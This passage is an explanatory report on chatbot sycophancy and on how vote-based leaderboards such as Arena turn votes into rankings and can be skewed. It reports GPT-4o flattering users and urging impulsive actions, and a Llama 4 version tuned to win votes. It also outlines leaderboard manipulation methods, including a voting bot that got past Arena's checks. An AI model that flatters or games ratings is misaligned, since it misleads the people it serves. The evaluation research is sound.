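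The longest study followed 1,364 people for three weeks. A control group had no chatbot. The others had up to 12 chatbot conversations about personal matters, such as ending a friendship or neglecting sleep, and rated each conversation right afterwards. The table compares the sycophantic version of the chatbot with the neutral one.

| Measure | When people reported it | Result for the sycophantic version |
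|---|---|---|
| Feeling understood by the chatbot | after each conversation | higher |
| Helpfulness of the conversation | after each conversation | higher |
| Mood | after each conversation | better |
| Feeling understood by other people | at the end | no significant difference |
| Intellectual humility | at the end | no significant difference |
| Time spent with other people | during the three weeks | no significant difference |
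| Satisfaction with social interactions | during the three weeks | lower, 5.51 against 5.70 out of 7 |

The immediate ratings would therefore have favoured a chatbot that produced none of the wider benefits the researchers looked for and may have done a small harm. If we picked one person at random from each group, the one with the sycophantic chatbot would report lower social satisfaction about 56 per cent of the time. Ibrahim and colleagues had planned this measure as exploratory, so the result needs repeating before anyone relies on it. They also chose topics in which the user had done or was considering something unwise, where flattery is most likely to cause trouble.

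People rate their own social satisfaction, so the ratings may have changed because their standards did. Someone used to a chatbot that understands her at once may find her friends less satisfying, even though they treat her as they always have. The researchers' analysis fits this explanation. People with the sycophantic version felt almost as well understood by the chatbot as by the people in their lives, and this narrower gap accounted for about 41 per cent of the difference in satisfaction. This kind of analysis can't establish which change caused the other.

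Comparing groups also doesn't show that the people who rated their conversations highest fared worst. To find out how well immediate ratings predict later outcomes, a developer would have to follow each person and correlate their ratings with their outcomes.

In a further experiment on conflict, with 1,099 people, Ibrahim and colleagues found that one conversation with the sycophantic version did not make people blame the other person more, or consider that person's perspective less, than one with the neutral version. Some of the large differences in Cheng and colleagues' experiments may therefore have arisen because the critical replies made people more willing to apologise. This remains a guess, because the two papers used different questions.

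### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

In April 2025, OpenAI unintentionally made ChatGPT sycophantic. According to its *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o on 25 April and began withdrawing it three days later. The updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them towards impulsive actions. OpenAI said this behaviour could raise safety concerns, including about mental health and emotional over-reliance.

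In OpenAI's view, ChatGPT became sycophantic partly because the company had begun using thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of its replies as an additional training signal. OpenAI later said that this may have weakened the main signal, "which had been holding sycophancy in check", as quoted in *OpenAI admits it screwed up testing its ‘sychophant-y’ ChatGPT update*. It also acknowledged that user feedback can favour agreeable replies. In its first explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), OpenAI said that it had focused too much on short-term feedback and had not fully accounted for how people's use of ChatGPT changes over time.

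Before release, OpenAI's offline evaluations gave positive results, and so did A/B tests, in which different users get different versions and the company compares their responses. Some expert testers, however, thought the model seemed "slightly off". *The User Is Always… a Genius!* reports that their instructions covered tone and style but not sycophancy. OpenAI trusted the users' verdict over the testers' and released the update.

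A larger A/B test probably wouldn't have changed that decision, since most users may share a bias toward agreement. The testers' remark was poor evidence for a different reason, because nobody could confirm or fix a fault described only as "slightly off".

Users then complained, which seems odd if users had preferred the new version. Perhaps the people who complained weren't those who had liked it. Users may also have tired of repeated praise. Some may have been reacting to a chatbot's praise for somebody else's bad idea, in which they had no stake. OpenAI's accounts don't settle which explanation is right. They are also a company's diagnosis of its own mistake, and the company makes only a cautious claim about the thumbs data.

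The journalist Carl Franzen reported that OpenAI then changed its release process so that problems with a model's personality, reliability or honesty could block a launch. He also reported that the company accepted that numbers alone aren't always the best guide and that feedback from experienced testers is key. OpenAI promised to change its training and standing instructions to steer the model away from sycophancy. The new rule can only work if testers recognise the problem, so they need a specific question to answer, such as whether the reply praised a plan without mentioning an obvious risk.

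### Asking about both sides of a quarrel

Testers can look for sycophancy even when they don't know who is right. In the test that Naveed and Fain ran on 1,591 conflicts, a chatbot that excuses both people in a conflict has usually told at least one of them what they wanted to hear. For the quarrel, a tester would enter the woman's account, then start a new conversation and enter the same events as the friend would describe them. If the chatbot tells the woman that her friend is childish and tells the friend that the woman is childish, its agreement is very little evidence that either of them is right.

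Excusing both sides can be right, since some quarrels are nobody's fault. Even the objective persona did it in 19.4 per cent of pairs, so the test is more useful for comparing chatbots than for judging a single verdict. It also needs a fair second account, which the woman herself would find difficult to write.

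## How votes become rankings, and how errors carry through

If the woman with the quarrel had typed her message into Arena, her click on the sympathetic reply would have counted as a win for the chatbot that wrote it. Arena combines these votes into a score for each chatbot. Random errors partly cancel out when the votes are combined, but errors that many voters share carry through to the ranking.

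### Who votes on Arena, and how it counts ties

Arena opened in April 2023 as Chatbot Arena, later became LMArena, and took its present name in January 2026. Anyone can vote, as often as they like. Arena describes its voters as a mix of AI enthusiasts, students, researchers, developers and everyday users. They are self-selected, whereas HUMAINE recruited a demographically balanced sample. Voters see replies from two unnamed chatbots and can pick one or call a tie.

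Since March 2026, Arena has also turned a tenth of its ordinary chats into comparisons, and in May it began counting those votes. Arena reports that these chats contain longer and harder requests and more programming. The extra votes make the ranking more precise, but they also change what it measures by giving more weight to these kinds of requests.

Arena treats a tie as half a win for each model. Huang, Shen and colleagues (2025) explain in *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences Can Change Top Large Language Model Rankings* that it does this by entering every decisive vote twice and every tie as one win and one loss. This loses some information, because a chatbot that wins 60 of 100 comparisons and loses 40 gets the same score as one that wins 20 and ties 80, although voters usually couldn't choose between the second chatbot and its opponent.

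### The Bradley-Terry model

Arena calculates its scores with the Bradley-Terry model, which it also uses, with extra terms, for style control. On the scale that Arena displays, the formula is:

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + 10^((*R*_B − *R*_A) / 400))

*R*_A and *R*_B are the two chatbots' scores. Equal scores mean an even contest, and a lead of 400 points means odds of ten to one. To go from votes to scores, we turn the formula round. If A wins a share *p* of the votes against B, its lead is:

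*R*_A − *R*_B = 400 × log₁₀(*p* / (1 − *p*))

Suppose A wins 60 votes out of 100. Its lead is 400 × log₁₀(0.6 / 0.4), or about 70 points. The standard error is roughly 174 / √(*np*(1 − *p*)), where *n* is the number of votes and *p* is A's share of them. Here that is 174 / √24, or about 35 points, so the 95 per cent interval for A's lead runs from almost nothing to about 140 points. With 10,000 votes and the same 60 per cent share, the interval would shrink to about 7 points either way.

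A real ranking includes many models, and voters compare most pairs only a few times. The software looks for the scores that make all the recorded votes most probable. If model A usually beats B and B usually beats C, the software can place A above C even if no voter has compared them directly.

Turning votes into a ranking only works if one score per chatbot is enough to describe people's preferences. If chatbot A beat B, B beat C and C beat A, each by 60 to 40 over the same number of votes, the software would give all three the same score and wrongly predict an even split for each pair.

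The intervals also assume that votes are independent. Huang and colleagues point out that one person may vote on several prompts and that the site's users may resemble each other, so the published intervals are probably somewhat too narrow.

### Random votes and shared bias

Suppose chatbot A would get 60 per cent of the votes if everyone read both replies, but 30 per cent of voters click at random. A's expected share is then 0.7 × 0.6 + 0.3 × 0.5, or 57 per cent, and its rating lead falls from 70 points to about 49. A still ranks higher. The main effect is that Arena needs about 200 votes instead of 100 before the confidence interval excludes a tie.

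Now suppose the same 30 per cent always pick the more flattering reply, and B's replies are the more flattering ones. A's share falls to 0.7 × 0.6, or 42 per cent, and it trails by about 56 points. If just one vote in six went automatically to B, A's lead would disappear, and collecting more votes would not restore it.

The Bradley-Terry model uses only wins, losses and ties, so it can't distinguish these cases. Arena can correct for a bias if it can measure the cause in each comparison, as it does for a reply's length or position on the screen. Flattery would be much harder to correct for, because someone would have to decide how much praise the user deserved in each conversation.

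### How two votes changed first place

Huang and colleagues looked for the smallest number of votes whose removal would change the top-ranked model. Testing every combination would take far too long, so they estimated how much each vote affected the gap between two models, removed the most influential votes, and recalculated the scores to check. Among 57,477 votes from Arena, removing two swapped the top two models, both preview versions of GPT-4.

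In each of the two votes, one of those GPT-4 versions lost to a much weaker model. One user asked how to make a Python package, and the other wanted ideas for C++ projects to put on a CV. Huang and colleagues used an AI model to judge which answer a typical user would have preferred, and it chose GPT-4's in both cases.

Surprising results like these have the most influence on a score. If the model gives GPT-4 a 95 per cent chance of beating a weak opponent, a loss changes its score about 19 times as much as a win. Even so, for a chatbot with 2,000 votes that wins about four in five, removing two such losses adds only about one point. A one-point lead corresponds to winning 50.14 per cent of votes, so the two versions of GPT-4 were probably nearly tied.

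When only two models are compared, the removal test gives much the same information as an ordinary confidence interval. If A leads B by 5,001 votes to 4,999, removing three of A's wins puts B ahead. The interval doesn't exclude a tie until A has about 5,098 of the 10,000 votes, and at that point you would have to remove 197 of A's wins to put B ahead.

Huang and colleagues ran a similar check on the Arena data by deleting the closest rivals and repeating the test. They also applied it to other sets of results, including MT-bench, an older comparison of six chatbots on 80 prepared questions.

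| Results tested | Removals that changed first place | Total |
|---|---|---|
| Arena | 2 | 57,477 |
| Arena, leaving out the model in second place | 38 | 57,477 |
| Arena, leaving out second to fifth place | 63 | 57,477 |
| Professional basketball games (NBA) | 17 | 109,892 |
| MT-bench, human judges | 92 | 3,355 |

Much of the fragility therefore came from the near-tie, though 63 votes is only about 0.1 per cent of the total. Those votes were chosen because they all shifted the ranking in the same direction. When Huang and colleagues instead deleted 1 per cent of the Arena votes at random, about 575, the same model stayed first in 77 out of 100 trials. For all the other data they tested, the leader stayed first in every trial.

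They suggest that MT-bench held up better because it used expert judges, mostly graduate students, and questions designed to separate good models from weaker ones. That may have helped, but the gap between its top two models, GPT-4 and the first version of Claude, may simply have been larger than the gap between two versions of GPT-4. The basketball result also counts against blaming the voters, because removing 17 of more than 100,000 games changed the top team even though game results don't depend on anyone's opinion.

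Ranking by intervals doesn't remove the problem entirely, because some model will be close to any cut-off. Under a method that Arena used at the time, models shared a rank when their intervals overlapped. Removing 29 votes was enough to add a model to those sharing first place. This is a milder kind of fragility, because none of the leaders lost their position.

### Careless and hostile votes

In *Challenges in Trustworthy Human Evaluation of Chatbots*, Zhao, Rush and Goyal (2024) replaced some votes in the same Arena dataset with random ones, rather than removing them, to simulate careless users. They treated the dataset's original ranking as correct and tracked three small models that are now long out of date.

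With 10 per cent of votes random, one model rose from 39th to 34th place, another fell from 36th to 41st, and the third stayed 21st. These moves look like luck. On average, random votes shrink the gaps between scores but keep the order, as the earlier arithmetic showed, but models with few votes can still change places by chance. The three together appeared in less than a tenth of the comparisons, so a typical score among them was uncertain by at least 15 points either way. The model that rose five places had fallen two when 5 per cent of votes were random, which also suggests luck.

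Hostile votes have a more consistent effect. When Zhao, Rush and Goyal assumed that 10 per cent of votes came from someone promoting a particular model, each of the three models rose at least four places. If a chatbot normally wins half its votes and one vote in ten becomes an automatic win, its share of wins rises to 55 per cent and its score rises by about 35 points.

Hiding the models' names doesn't stop a developer from recognising its own model's replies. The developer can run its model on the same prompt and calculate how likely that model was to have written each word of a reply. This way, Zhao, Rush and Goyal recognised replies from three models 91 to 100 per cent of the time, and correctly ruled out 87 to 90 per cent of replies from others. They also tested Arena's defences in October 2024 with a program that submitted 100 prompts and voted on the replies, and it got past the site's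 checks for automated visitors. They made every vote a tie to avoid favouring any model.

They didn't try to change the live ranking, so the test shows that a program could vote, but not whether it could have cast enough votes to change the ranking without Arena noticing. Huang and colleagues cite Min and colleagues (2025), who found that a few hundred planted votes among 1.7 million could change the top ranks. *Exploring and Mitigating Adversarial Manipulation of Voting-Based Leaderboards* (2025) reached a similar conclusion about attacks that identify a model and vote for or against it. Its researchers, who were working with Arena on defences, recommended making voters identify themselves and limiting how fast they can vote.

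Careless votes may be harder to find than planted ones, because they look like honest disagreement. Zhao, Rush and Goyal had four computer science students judge answers to open-ended questions, such as how to improve the education system. The students had clear instructions and unlimited time, but their chance-corrected agreement was at most 0.27 on any quality for any pair of models. A filter that discarded votes for disagreeing with the majority would also have discarded votes from these students.

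Zhao, Rush and Goyal suggest checking whether each user's votes produce roughly the same ranking of models as everyone else's. This might catch someone who votes at random hundreds of times, but it can't do much about a visitor who votes only five times. It could also wrongly exclude people with unusual but consistent tastes.

### Testing many versions and publishing one score

Developers can also affect the ranking without casting any votes. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) examined about two million Arena comparisons and found that some companies had tested many private versions of a model and published the score of only one. The researchers counted 27 private versions from Meta shortly before it released Llama 4 in April 2025, 10 from Google between January and March, and none from academic laboratories.

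Choosing the best of many scores favours lucky ones. Suppose a developer submits 27 identical copies of a chatbot and each gets 1,000 votes. Each score has a standard error of about 11 points, and the highest of the 27 will on average be about 22 points too high. With 3,000 votes each, the highest will on average be about 13 points too high.

In a small test, Singh and colleagues submitted two identical copies of Aya-Vision-8B to Arena. One scored 1,069 and the other 1,052, with four other models ranked between them. Arena replied that the intervals overlapped, so the difference was ordinary statistical noise. That is true, but it doesn't answer the criticism, because a developer who publishes only the higher score benefits from that noise.

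The two sides also disagreed about how large the benefit is. Singh and colleagues reported from simulations a gain of about 100 points with ten versions in one passage of their paper, and about 50 points with twenty in another. Arena objected that the result depended on how different the researchers assumed the versions would be. It estimated a gain of about 11 points after 50 tests with 3,000 votes, which would shrink as new votes came in.

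Part of the gap comes from counting different things. The simulated versions differed in their true ability to win votes, so choosing the one with the highest score brought a real improvement as well as some luck. New votes gradually remove the luck but not the improvement. Arena considers this a benefit, since it helps developers find their best models. Whether users also benefit depends on why that version won, because it may have won by flattering people.

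Companies with many models on the site also receive more of its data. Singh and colleagues estimated that OpenAI had received 20.4 per cent and Google 19.2 per cent, while 83 open-weight models, which anyone can download, shared 29.7 per cent. When they trained a model on a mixture containing 70 per cent Arena data, its win rate on a test called ArenaHard rose from 23.5 to 49.9 per cent, but it improved little on other tasks. Arena pointed out that an AI model judges ArenaHard, so the experiment doesn't show how much the model would have gained with human voters.

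Both sides have a commercial interest. Several of the researchers work for Cohere, which develops models and enters them on Arena, while Arena sells evaluations to developers. Arena also denied favouring large companies and said it had tested nine unreleased models for Cohere in the first months of 2025. But Willison, a programmer who writes about AI, thought its first response avoided the main point. If a company can hide all its lower scores, the public learns less about how good its models usually are.

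### The Llama 4 episode

In April 2025, Meta's Llama 4 Maverick reached second place on Arena. This puzzled users, because the model they could use seemed worse than others ranked below it. According to the press report *Researchers Say the Most Popular Tool for Grading AIs Unfairly Favors Meta*, Meta had entered a slightly different version that it described as "optimized for conversationality". The annotation company Surge AI, which has an interest in criticising rankings based on volunteers' votes, describes that version answering a question about the time with bullet points, bold text and emoji, but without giving the time.

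Voters' preference for this version wasn't due to chance. In a dataset released that July, which LMArena's *Arena-Rank* uses as an example, the experimental Maverick still ranked ninth, with an interval of only 8 points either way. The score reliably reflected how often voters chose that version, but it was a misleading guide to the Maverick that people could download, and it didn't show that either version gave good answers.

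The episode shows that a developer can tune a model's manner to win votes. Since the votes were genuine, better detection of bots or careless users wouldn't have helped. Singh and colleagues don't show that Meta chose this version by comparing 27 results, because they couldn't see the private versions' scores.

### What Arena has changed

Arena now has stricter rules about which model a score belongs to. Its current policy, *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation*, requires a developer that wants a score listed before a model's general release to confirm in writing that the tested and released versions are identical. If they turn out to differ, Arena removes the model until it can test it again. This would have caught the mismatch with Maverick, but Meta could still have kept the high rank by releasing the emoji-filled version to everyone.

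The April 2026 version of Arena's policy, *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation*, also allowed developers to choose a system prompt, the hidden instructions that shape a chatbot's manner. The current version doesn't mention this option.

Developers may still test several private versions and withdraw them without publishing the results. Singh and colleagues had called on Arena to publish every score and limit the number of private versions, for example to three at a time. Instead, Arena marks the score of a model tested before release as preliminary until it has enough new votes. The new votes correct fairly well for scores that were high by luck. If a version starts 22 points too high after 1,000 votes, another 2,000 would cut the error to about 7 points, even if Arena still counted the first 1,000.

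Singh and colleagues also found that 205 of 243 public models had largely stopped appearing in comparisons, though Arena listed only 47 as retired. Retired models keep scores based on old prompts and opponents, so they are harder to compare with new models. Arena now publishes a list of the models it retires and has released the software that calculates the scores.

The leaderboard also makes uncertainty clearer by showing a "rank spread" beside each model's rank. This is the range from the best to the worst position the model could hold, given all the models' intervals. The best position is one plus the number of models whose entire interval lies above the model's own. The worst is the number of models, including the model itself, whose interval reaches above the bottom of the model's interval.

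In July 2026, Arena added a ranking that accounts for factual accuracy as well as preference, according to its *Product Changelog*. This could help with errors that voters overlook. Arena also launched AutoEvals that month, which ranks models using reward models based on millions of its users' preferences. Any bias those users share could then affect the scores of chatbots that no person had rated.

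### What a ranking can still establish

The table illustrates how much a rank can mean, using July 2025 data for six of the top ten models, all since superseded. The last two columns are calculated from the published scores and intervals, and the possible ranks are based on only the top ten models.

| Model | Score | 95% interval | Possible ranks | Expected vote share for Gemini 2.5 Pro against it |
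|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 1,124 | 1,118–1,131 | 1 | – |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, March preview | 1,098 | 1,082–1,114 | 2–6 | 54% |
| Grok 4 | 1,093 | 1,078–1,108 | 2–8 | 54% |
| o3 | 1,079 | 1,073–1,086 | 2–9 | 56% |
| Llama 4 Maverick, experimental | 1,067 | 1,059–1,075 | 4–10 | 58% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 1,061 | 1,055–1,067 | 6–10 | 59% |

Gemini 2.5 Pro's first place was secure among these voters, but o3 could have been anywhere from second to ninth. Even Gemini would have lost about two in five votes to the tenth-place model, counting each tie as half a vote. Someone choosing between two of these models for their own use would have learned more by trying both than by comparing their ranks.

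Voting errors are much less likely to account for large gaps. If model A leads model B by 200 points, voters prefer A about 76 per cent of the time. If attentive voters prefer A at that rate, random clicks alone wouldn't be expected to reverse the order, and A would lose its lead only if about a third of all votes went to B automatically. A developer can reasonably conclude from such a gap that people like Arena's voters will prefer A's replies on the kinds of prompt they enter.

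Even a gap this large wouldn't show that A is warmer or more attentive, just as a single click wouldn't. It also wouldn't show that people in distress prefer A, since they may be a small share of voters. A company building a chatbot for people in distress would need to recruit them and ask about the quality it cares about, even if that meant collecting hundreds of ratings instead of millions.
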